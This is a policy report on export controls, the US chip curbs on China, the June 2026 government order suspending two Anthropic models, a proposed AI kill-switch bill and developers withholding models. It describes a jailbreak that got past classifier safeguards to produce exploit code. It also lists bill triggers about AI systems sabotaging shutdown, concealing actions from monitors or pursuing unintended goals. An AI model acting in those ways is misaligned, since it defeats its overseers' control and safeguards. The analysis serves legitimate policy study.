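The two pauses went wrong in different ways because they defined the forbidden work differently. The 1976 guidelines classified experiments mainly by technique and by the source of the DNA. Researchers could usually tell in advance which rule applied, but the rules treated two ways of making the same insulin differently, even though the resulting bacteria were much alike. NIH later closed that gap, and its guidelines now cover synthetic DNA too. In August 2026 it proposed replacing them. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), open for public comment until 19 October, would cover all biological hazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research.

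Rules on gain-of-function research instead restrict experiments by their outcome, so a scientist can't avoid them by finding another way to make a virus more transmissible. But researchers often do experiments because they don't know the outcome, so officials have to regulate what experts expect to happen. The 2014 pause covered results that scientists could "reasonably" anticipate. The 2026 policy covers possible results with a "non-trivial likelihood", and also requires a forecast of whether they could seriously harm society. People who would ban dangerous AI research face a similar problem in predicting results.

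Tuberculosis research shows how hard this is. Twelve of the suspended awards came under the part of the order about making a microbe resistant to treatment. According to Treatment Action Group, most of the suspended studies look for genes that already help the bacterium survive drugs or evade the immune system, and some try to weaken the bacterium. An official who reads the definition broadly will stop such work, while one who reads it narrowly may allow an experiment like those in the Wuhan dispute. Lipsitch, who had cautiously welcomed the 2025 order, said the new policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted from Science in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The penalties give universities a reason to choose the restrictive reading, since losing five years of federal money would be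 worse for them than dropping a harmless project.

The policy also leaves open two substitutes, computational research and privately funded experiments. It bans purely computational research, even to design new biological agents, only if a foreign organisation on the government's list of concerns takes part. Universities that take federal money must report such privately funded work to the government every year, but a company with no federal funding receives only a recommendation and a warning that ignoring it may count against later applications. By August 1978 all three insulin groups had private backers, and biotechnology companies have far more money now. The U.S. government acknowledges in the policy's first footnote that stopping all such research would require a new law.

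## AI chips, 2022–2026: denying rivals the equipment

Hundreds of laboratories have the equipment to alter a virus, but AI developers everywhere depend on one company in Taiwan for nearly all of the best chips. Since October 2022 the United States has used that dependence to hold back AI development in China. It has limited which chips Chinese companies can buy and, since November 2026, how many they can rent abroad, but it has not closed any Chinese laboratory.

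### Few plants and one machine maker

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most AI chips but has them made by the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which prints the circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells those machines. Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory next to the processor to feed it data quickly enough. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory.

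An EUV machine fires a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second. The tin gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and extremely smooth mirrors focus it into patterns finer than older machines can print in one exposure. Building such a machine takes much tacit knowledge, which is spread across ASML and suppliers such as the German mirror maker Zeiss. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has never let ASML ship one to China. Chinese chipmakers use older machines and expose the same layer several times, which costs more and spoils more chips.

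Advanced chips are therefore the closest thing AI has to a bottleneck, but they are much harder to control than enriched uranium because Nvidia sells millions of them to ordinary businesses, and customers can use a chip without possessing it. For example, a company in Beijing can train a model over the internet on a computer in Malaysia.

### From banned chips to rented ones

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both its calculating speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that calculated just as fast but had slower links. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 2,000 of these chips to train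 the model that made it famous. BIS dropped the link-speed test a year after the first rule, and Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the processing performance of its H100 but faster memory, making it good for running models but poor for training them.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and for some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In April it had stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock, but the administration allowed sales again in July. In December it announced that it would permit sales to China of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing performance. Under the conditions published in the Federal Register (2026) in January,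 shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of what American customers received, and making the chips could not take factory capacity from American orders.

Chinese companies could still get around these limits by renting. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that their foreign subsidiaries needed licences to buy advanced chips, but a subsidiary could rent computing time without buying any. Under a rule of 19 November 2026, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Linked data centres count as one. Data centres already supplying such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS also added licence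 requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. There is an exception for American companies operating in those countries.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates this figure by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the Beijing company Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026. At 40% of their top speed, a realistic rate, 760 H100s would need more than seven months to perform that many operations. Based on a rougher Epoch estimate, they would need about seven years to train OpenAI's GPT-5. A developer with 760 H100s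 could therefore run experiments but could hardly train a competitive model.

American policy has changed direction so often that Chinese companies can't plan around either a ban or a steady supply. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new BIS rule, according to BIS (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS may be less eager to enforce a rule that others wrote, although it is far too early to tell.

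### How far behind are Chinese models?

The usual measure is the lag, meaning how long ago the leaders reached a follower's current level. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts back from the day an open-weight model's weights become public to the first publicly available proprietary model that scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines many tests on a common scale. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so by 3 December it was 93 days.

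Epoch AI compares models on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead uses data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. The best closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight models can, and the length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking and related skills.

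CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, used a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ, like a student, and each task has a difficulty δ, like an exam question. The chance of a correct answer is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ)), which is one-half when ability equals difficulty and approaches 1 as ability rises above difficulty. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, draws a trend line through the leading American models, and finds when that line passed the Chinese model's ability.

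| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model with proprietary models, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight with closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Open-weight with closed models, by length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Two Chinese open-weight models with closed models, on cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese with American models, average since 2023 | 7 months |
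| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with leading American models, April 2026 | 8 months |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind, and yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, got 2.2 months for the same model from another index by Artificial Analysis. CAISI's estimate was eight months. On a well-known public test of software engineering, V4 Pro scored 74% against 81% for GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison. On an unpublished test of translating code between programming languages, it scored 44% against 78%. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* similarly found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, sometimes without meaning to, so the private tests are probably the better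 guide. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw the results, which DeepSeek had no obligation to do.

The estimated lag also depends on how it is calculated. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that scores jump with each new model, so a follower's score usually falls between those of two of the leader's models. Measuring the lag from the release of the higher-scoring one, as Raschka does, makes it look shorter than it is. None of these estimates includes the American companies' unreleased models.

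Most evidence suggests that the gap between US and Chinese AI narrowed between 2024 and 2026, though unevenly. yaroslavvb put it at nearly ten months when DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, and at two to three and a half months by mid-2026. AISI's figure had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Bloomberg Intelligence measures the gap in scores instead of time. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) put the Chinese shortfall at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. But Epoch's average for open-weight models rose slightly, from three months in an earlier estimate to four, and one good release can shift any of the time estimates by months.

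In July 2026 the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 persuaded some people that China had closed the gap with the United States. K3 beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models in a test of front-end coding, as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported, and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". K3 had caught up in some commercially valuable skills, but tests by the British and American institutes showed that it still lagged in one of the most dangerous, exploiting software flaws. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the release, describes giving K3 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never took full control of the program, while the best American models did so on about 20 of the 41.

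### Slower models or home-grown chips

The lag does not show how much time the controls have gained. China might be behind even without them, because American companies have more money and started earlier. Epoch's comparison begins in 2023, when the controls were already in force, so it does not show the lag before them. If Chinese companies would otherwise have drawn level by now, the controls have delayed them by the whole lag, three to eight months on current estimates. The delay is shorter if they would have trailed anyway, and longer only if they would have been ahead.

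Better evidence comes from what Chinese companies expect to lose. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the company expects this gap to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. As a rough calculation, if each new model starts two months behind, Moonshot is five months behind on average when it releases every six months, and eight when it releases every twelve. Losing overseas computing power would therefore set Moonshot back by about three months, or more if each model also started further behind. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag for Chinese models at up to nine months.

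These forecasts come from anonymous sources, but there are early signs that the rule is having an effect. The Business Times also reported that Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip had fallen by 7% since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. Rents would be expected to fall if a large group of customers had to leave, though they fall for other reasons too.

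Opponents of the controls argue that they push China to make its own chips. A ban on Nvidia's products gives Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, a large home market and the revenue to improve. But Huawei's output is limited too, because its manufacturers cannot buy EUV machines. The head of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions of more powerful ones. That December, Reuters reported that a Chinese laboratory had a prototype EUV machine that produced the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip. If the project succeeds, the equipment shortage will mostly disappear, and the controls will have helped to create a competitor to Nvidia. Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, though, so the controls may have hastened the effort but did not start it.

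The other argument is that developers become more efficient when chips are scarce. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a ninetieth of the computation that Elon Musk's xAI had used for Grok 4 six months earlier, and K2.5 scored slightly higher. The Grok figure is speculative and xAI used an unusually large amount of computation, but even GPT-5 probably took eleven times as much as K2.5 and scored only two points higher. In November 2026 the Beijing company Z.AI released GLM-5.4, based on a model with 750 billion parameters (individual weights). Z.AI says that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size.

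Efficient methods let developers do more with each chip, which weakens controls based on chip counts, but having more chips is still an advantage. American companies can read Chinese papers and download Chinese models, then apply the same methods to much larger clusters. Training a model to a given level also takes less computation every year for everybody, so a follower that reaches last year's level with less computation may not have learned to do so because chips were scarce. The controls have probably delayed Chinese developers by some months so far, but their effect on China's chip industry will take years to judge.

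### Stockpiles, smuggling and borrowed answers

Chip controls do not apply to chips a buyer already owns. High-Flyer, the investment fund behind DeepSeek, had about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the first rule took effect. Such a stockpile loses value as newer chips appear, but it can support several years of research.

Smuggling is harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. That is more than 180 times the number of H100s that a data centre may supply to Chinese customers without a licence under the new rule. But smuggled chips are useful for training only if a company can gather enough of them in one place.

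Chinese developers can also save computation by distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, later also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder suggested that this might help explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests and badly at hacking. If the accusations are right, part of the computation behind the Chinese models took place on American chips, and the comparison with Grok 4 exaggerates Moonshot's efficiency.

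Export controls on chips do nothing to prevent distillation, but the American companies' own safeguards apparently make it harder. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. One of The Business Times' sources attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, and said that the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. The two measures reinforce each other, because a developer that can't copy another model's answers needs more computing power of its own. Distillation is also a poor way to overtake a leading developer, although it helps others catch up.

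### Slowing a rival and suppressing a capability

The controls were meant to keep China behind, not to prevent powerful AI from being built at all. The US government restricts chip sales to China while American companies train larger models than ever, and the January 2026 conditions protect those companies' supply of chips. Such a policy can succeed completely at keeping a rival behind without delaying the arrival of a dangerous capability.

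It can delay the spread of that capability, which matters most for open-weight models because nobody can recall them. In the joint British and American tests, Kimi K3 also broke into a simulated company network in one attempt out of ten, a task that takes a human expert about 20 hours. The best American models had succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten, and the institutes noted that success was no longer limited to a small set of models. The simulation had no defenders, so a real network would be harder to break into. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates.

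A few months' delay helps if defenders use it. A software company with access to the strongest American model can find and repair flaws before an equally capable model is free to download. But the repairs have to reach users in that time, and defenders face the same deadline with every new generation of models.

American developers publish weights too. On 3 December 2026 the strongest American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka placed 177 days behind the proprietary leaders, compared with 93 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the controls had eliminated every Chinese developer, the best model available to download that day would have been about twelve weeks further behind. The difference would have been larger a few days earlier, before Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December, and Amazon might not have released them at all without Chinese competition. To delay the capability itself,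 governments would have to use the chip bottleneck to restrict American companies too, as proposals for a worldwide halt would do.

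## The June 2026 order against Anthropic: a government cuts off an AI model

In June 2026 the US government used export law, which it had previously used to deny chips to China, to order the American AI developer Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers worldwide. The public version became available again after 19 days. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

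### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic offered the less restricted version, Mythos 5, only to a small group of trusted organisations that would use it to defend computer systems. It released Fable 5 to the general public, with a set of classifiers as the main extra protection. These are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking.

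At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the government's security concern.

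The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it took effect immediately, and the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone that evening but kept its older models available. With a few months' notice, it might have collected proof of citizenship and kept serving Americans, so the order's timing caused the general shutdown as much as its terms did.

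### The Amazon report

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. When they used it, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that it gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after it refused. Politico also reported that officials had asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily (cited in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow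 and had turned up only minor flaws. Its first statement described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. By 30 June it had also acknowledged the exploit code.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. If these results are right, an attacker who lost access to Fable could still use other models to do everything the Amazon researchers had demonstrated.

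The results come from the company whose product was at stake, but Amazon and the government had the same report and could check them. A more serious limitation is that the results show only that these particular flaws were easy, not how far the technique might have gone with harder ones. Anthropic had warned that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. An official reading Amazon's report on 12 June had some reason to fear that the technique was the beginning of one.

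### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets its export-control bureau, BIS, privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports, without first publishing a rule for comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department had fairly regularly sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but it had never sent one that covered all foreigners.

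Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. A 2018 statute lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Because the regulation concerns military intelligence, it is a poor basis for excluding civilians in a country like Canada.

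Both grounds also require an export. The rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Handing over the model's weights would probably qualify, but Anthropic's customers never receive them. They send questions over the internet and get answers, and in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 the bureau had not treated the remote use of software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

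The department's best reply may be that access does give away part of the technology, because a Chinese company could copy some of Fable's abilities by training on its answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the code its programmers wrote from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of such copying should matter for AI models when it doesn't for ordinary software.

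Rozenshtein suggested that individual answers might be controlled technology if they contained what someone needed to build a cyber weapon. That theory would justify blocking those answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work, which was what the two sides disputed.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order. It argued, among other things, that the models are informational materials, which revives the free-speech objection that government lawyers raised in 1978 to controls on cryptography papers. The department lifted the controls a week later, while the case was still at an early stage.

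### How access came back

Lutnick eased the order on 26 June with a second letter, which dealt only with Mythos 5 and exempted a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees. Tech Policy Press noted that the letter also exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff, who had had no access to their employer's best models for two weeks. The remaining controls ended on 30 June.

| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
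|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | General public | A small group of trusted partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | More than 100 US companies and federal agencies |
| From 1 July | General public | Approved US organisations, with others to follow |

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and CyberScoop expected it to make Fable even harder to use for defending computer systems.

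Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued work it had done with the government for nearly two years, so it is unclear how much the order contributed to these promises.

The company also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave attackers abilities they could not get from existing tools, worked for many kinds of attack, took little skill to use, or was easy to find. Judging by Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak in the Amazon report would have scored very low on the first criterion.

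### What the order left running

The order stopped very little compared with bombing a reactor or even locking a laboratory. It restricted access to two named models, but Anthropic kept the weights, and its American employees could go on working with them. The licence requirement did not stop the company from training a successor. The government reportedly had no plans to place similar controls on other companies' models, so GPT-5.5 stayed on sale.

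Excluding foreign staff was the part of the order most likely to slow research. Rozenshtein pointed out that it might bar some of the people needed to repair the safeguards and, over a longer period, would make foreign talent hard to keep. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that such orders would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to go home (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Two weeks was probably too short for either effect to matter much.

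The government also held back OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, which might otherwise have used Anthropic's absence to get ahead. It sent no letter this time. OpenAI had a new model, GPT-5.6, ready on 26 June, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had planned to open it to everyone and called the change "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

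It had no such influence over Chinese developers. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on American releases could help these developers build and sell competing models abroad. A single 19-day interruption is short compared with a Chinese lag of three to eight months. A similar wait before every release would cost American companies more sales, but it would delay their research by less than the wait itself, since they could keep training models and use the unreleased ones themselves.

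### From voluntary review to de facto licensing

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a much gentler system. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The NSA director would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and could help officials pick those partners. The order expressly stated that these provisions did not authorize mandatory licensing.

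A separate Just Security analysis argued that the president could not have made the system mandatory anyway, because courts would have immediately blocked a licensing requirement that had no statute behind it. The Commerce Department's letter showed that the government could still do a great deal before a court had time to intervene.

The agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August, but the administration did not publish it. Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the liberal Center for American Progress, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme is voluntary in name only. Officials now set the standards for a powerful model, help choose who sees it first, and influence when the public gets it. A company that declines to cooperate may fear the same treatment as Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the centre-right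 Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's restricted launch.

The limited release of GPT-5.6 is their best evidence. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to agree to it, since the company described it as a short-term step and the surest path to a wider release. Still, it is hard to believe that OpenAI ignored the order against Anthropic, which was then two weeks old and only partly lifted. If that order is why a request was enough to delay a competitor's release, it had more effect as a threat than as a shutdown.

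A threat to shut down a model for weeks is more credible than a threat to shut it down for a year. Rozenshtein noted that the government itself wanted to settle quickly, because a long ban on a leading model could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Developers also need to know what would trigger a shutdown. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who had access to it. A company that doesn't know what would trigger a shutdown may hold back safe models, or may decide that good relations with officials matter more than good safeguards.

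Conner gives deliberately partisan examples of possible abuse. The government could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. It could delay one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out because the framework is unpublished.

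### The Pentagon dispute

People were suspicious of the June order largely because of an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to accept contracts allowing it to use their models for "any lawful purpose", and Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. The Pentagon soon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which required the armed forces to drop its models and barred defence contractors from using them on government work.

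Anthropic sued, and a court ruled against the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company. Rozenshtein called the blacklisting "legally dubious", though he thought the June export order was at least legally plausible. In August, five months after the Pentagon announced the blacklisting, the administration was still defending it in federal court. The export order lasted 18 days. Judges can protect a company from a permanent ban, but a short shutdown may end before they consider the merits, so a company that wants its product back has good reason to negotiate rather than wait.

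The dispute also makes the government's motives in June hard to judge. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export order by writing that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, which makes the order look like punishment. But a different department issued it, the report that prompted it came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and officials soon asked OpenAI to limit a release too. Even Conner allows that another administration might have done something similar. A clear public standard would have helped an honest government as well as restraining a vindictive one.

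### A bill for shutdown orders

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July that would give the government an explicit power to switch models off. The sponsors complained that the Commerce Department had been forced to use an export law "awkwardly" against Fable and Mythos (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

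Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the largest AI companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users or suspend individual accounts. The requirement would apply to models whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The secretary of homeland security could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger, after finding that one of four kinds of incident had occurred outside testing:

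- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended behaviour kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

A company that disobeyed an order could face fines of up to $20 million a day. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to answer, with silence counting as a refusal. The shutdown would stay in force during that time. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, and the government would have to report every order to Congress. Anthropic had no such procedure available when it received the June order.

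The bill might not have authorised the June order. The Amazon researchers had shown that a person could misuse Fable, whereas the four triggers mostly concern a system that misbehaves by itself. Nobody had died or suffered known losses from the jailbreak, and the bill excludes incidents in structured testing. The government could argue that a jailbroken model is pursuing a goal its developer never intended, but that would stretch the definition beyond its purpose. If Congress wants the power to withdraw a model because criminals might use it, it needs to add a trigger for foreseeable misuse, which is much harder to define than a threshold of ten deaths.

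The third trigger has the opposite problem, because the bill sets no minimum level of harm for concealment. A model that hid one trivial action from a monitoring program could qualify. The secretary's response would have to be proportionate, which is some protection, but the secretary would still have wide discretion.

A shutdown order would also leave the capability intact, because the bill requires the company to preserve the model's weights, partly so that investigators can learn what went wrong. A mistaken order would therefore be easy to reverse, but a rival, a thief or a later administration could still use the weights. The bill would not apply to people who run downloaded open-weight models on their own computers.

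### Speed and error

Speed is the best argument for an emergency power. If instructions for a universal jailbreak of a model like Mythos appeared online, attackers could start using them the same day, and legislation and ordinary rulemaking would be too slow. Both models were offline within hours of Lutnick's letter.

Developers are also poor judges of their own products. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing that month, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, so it had a strong incentive to consider a jailbreak minor. It did not dispute the principle of outside control. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model that independent assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. Sponsors of the Kill Switch Act cite a poll in which 86% of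 voters wanted developers to have a guaranteed means of shutting their systems down. The poll is weaker support for the bill than it seems, because requiring a company to be able to shut down its system is different from letting a cabinet secretary order the shutdown.

In June the government acted quickly but without an independent assessment that it was willing to publish. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that officials had used no formal test and no agreed threshold. The obvious place to get an assessment was CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, which is part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers later judged both the old and the new safeguards to be extraordinarily strong. Testing a few weaker models against the Amazon report before sending the letter might have taken days, and would have shown whether Fable offered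 attackers anything new. Even days could be too long if criminals already had a jailbreak, but only a few researchers and officials knew of Amazon's.

The order was also poorly targeted. The jailbreak concerned Fable's safeguards, but the order also covered Mythos, which only vetted organisations could use. These companies and agencies were looking for flaws in important software, and they lost their best tool for two weeks. Anyone who wanted to repeat what the Amazon researchers had done could still use GPT-5.5. An order limited to Fable would have dealt with the reported danger and let the defenders continue their work.

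## Technology firms that hold back their own AI models

The US government needed an export order to take Fable 5 off the market, but a developer can decide not to release its own model. Developers have done this since 2019, either because they feared misuse or because a model failed their tests. They can keep using and building on the models they withhold. The public gets the capability when another developer releases an equivalent model, so the length of the delay depends mostly on rivals.

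### GPT-2 and its copies

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that had learned to write coherent paragraphs by predicting the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The full model had about 1.5 billion parameters, but OpenAI at first released only a version with 124 million, citing "concerns about malicious applications" in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It then released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August.

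Others reproduced the full model before OpenAI released it. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, described in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* how he had trained a copy in about a week on Google's cloud processors. He admitted in an *Addendum* that it performed significantly worse than the original, and after talking to OpenAI he decided not to publish it. In August two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, trained their own version and put the weights online. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues pointed out that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being difficult to replicate.

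By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. Several developers of similar models, including Hugging Face and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, also held back their largest versions. The public therefore waited longer than if OpenAI alone had done so. But shared restraint lasts only until one group releases its model. If five groups have a model and each is 80% likely to keep it private, the chance that all five will is only about one in three.

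The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported that OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November. Larger language models were already public, but OpenAI completed the staged release to give other developers an example of the whole process.

### Who had Mythos, and who caught up

In 2026 Anthropic withheld a far more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. It announced the model on 7 April and offered it only to organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organisations. The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House urged the company in late April not to widen access.

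On 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries. It said a general release would need safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later the company released Fable 5 to the public and kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for vetted users. The public had waited nine weeks for a model of this class. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, also went only to a small set of vetted organisations.

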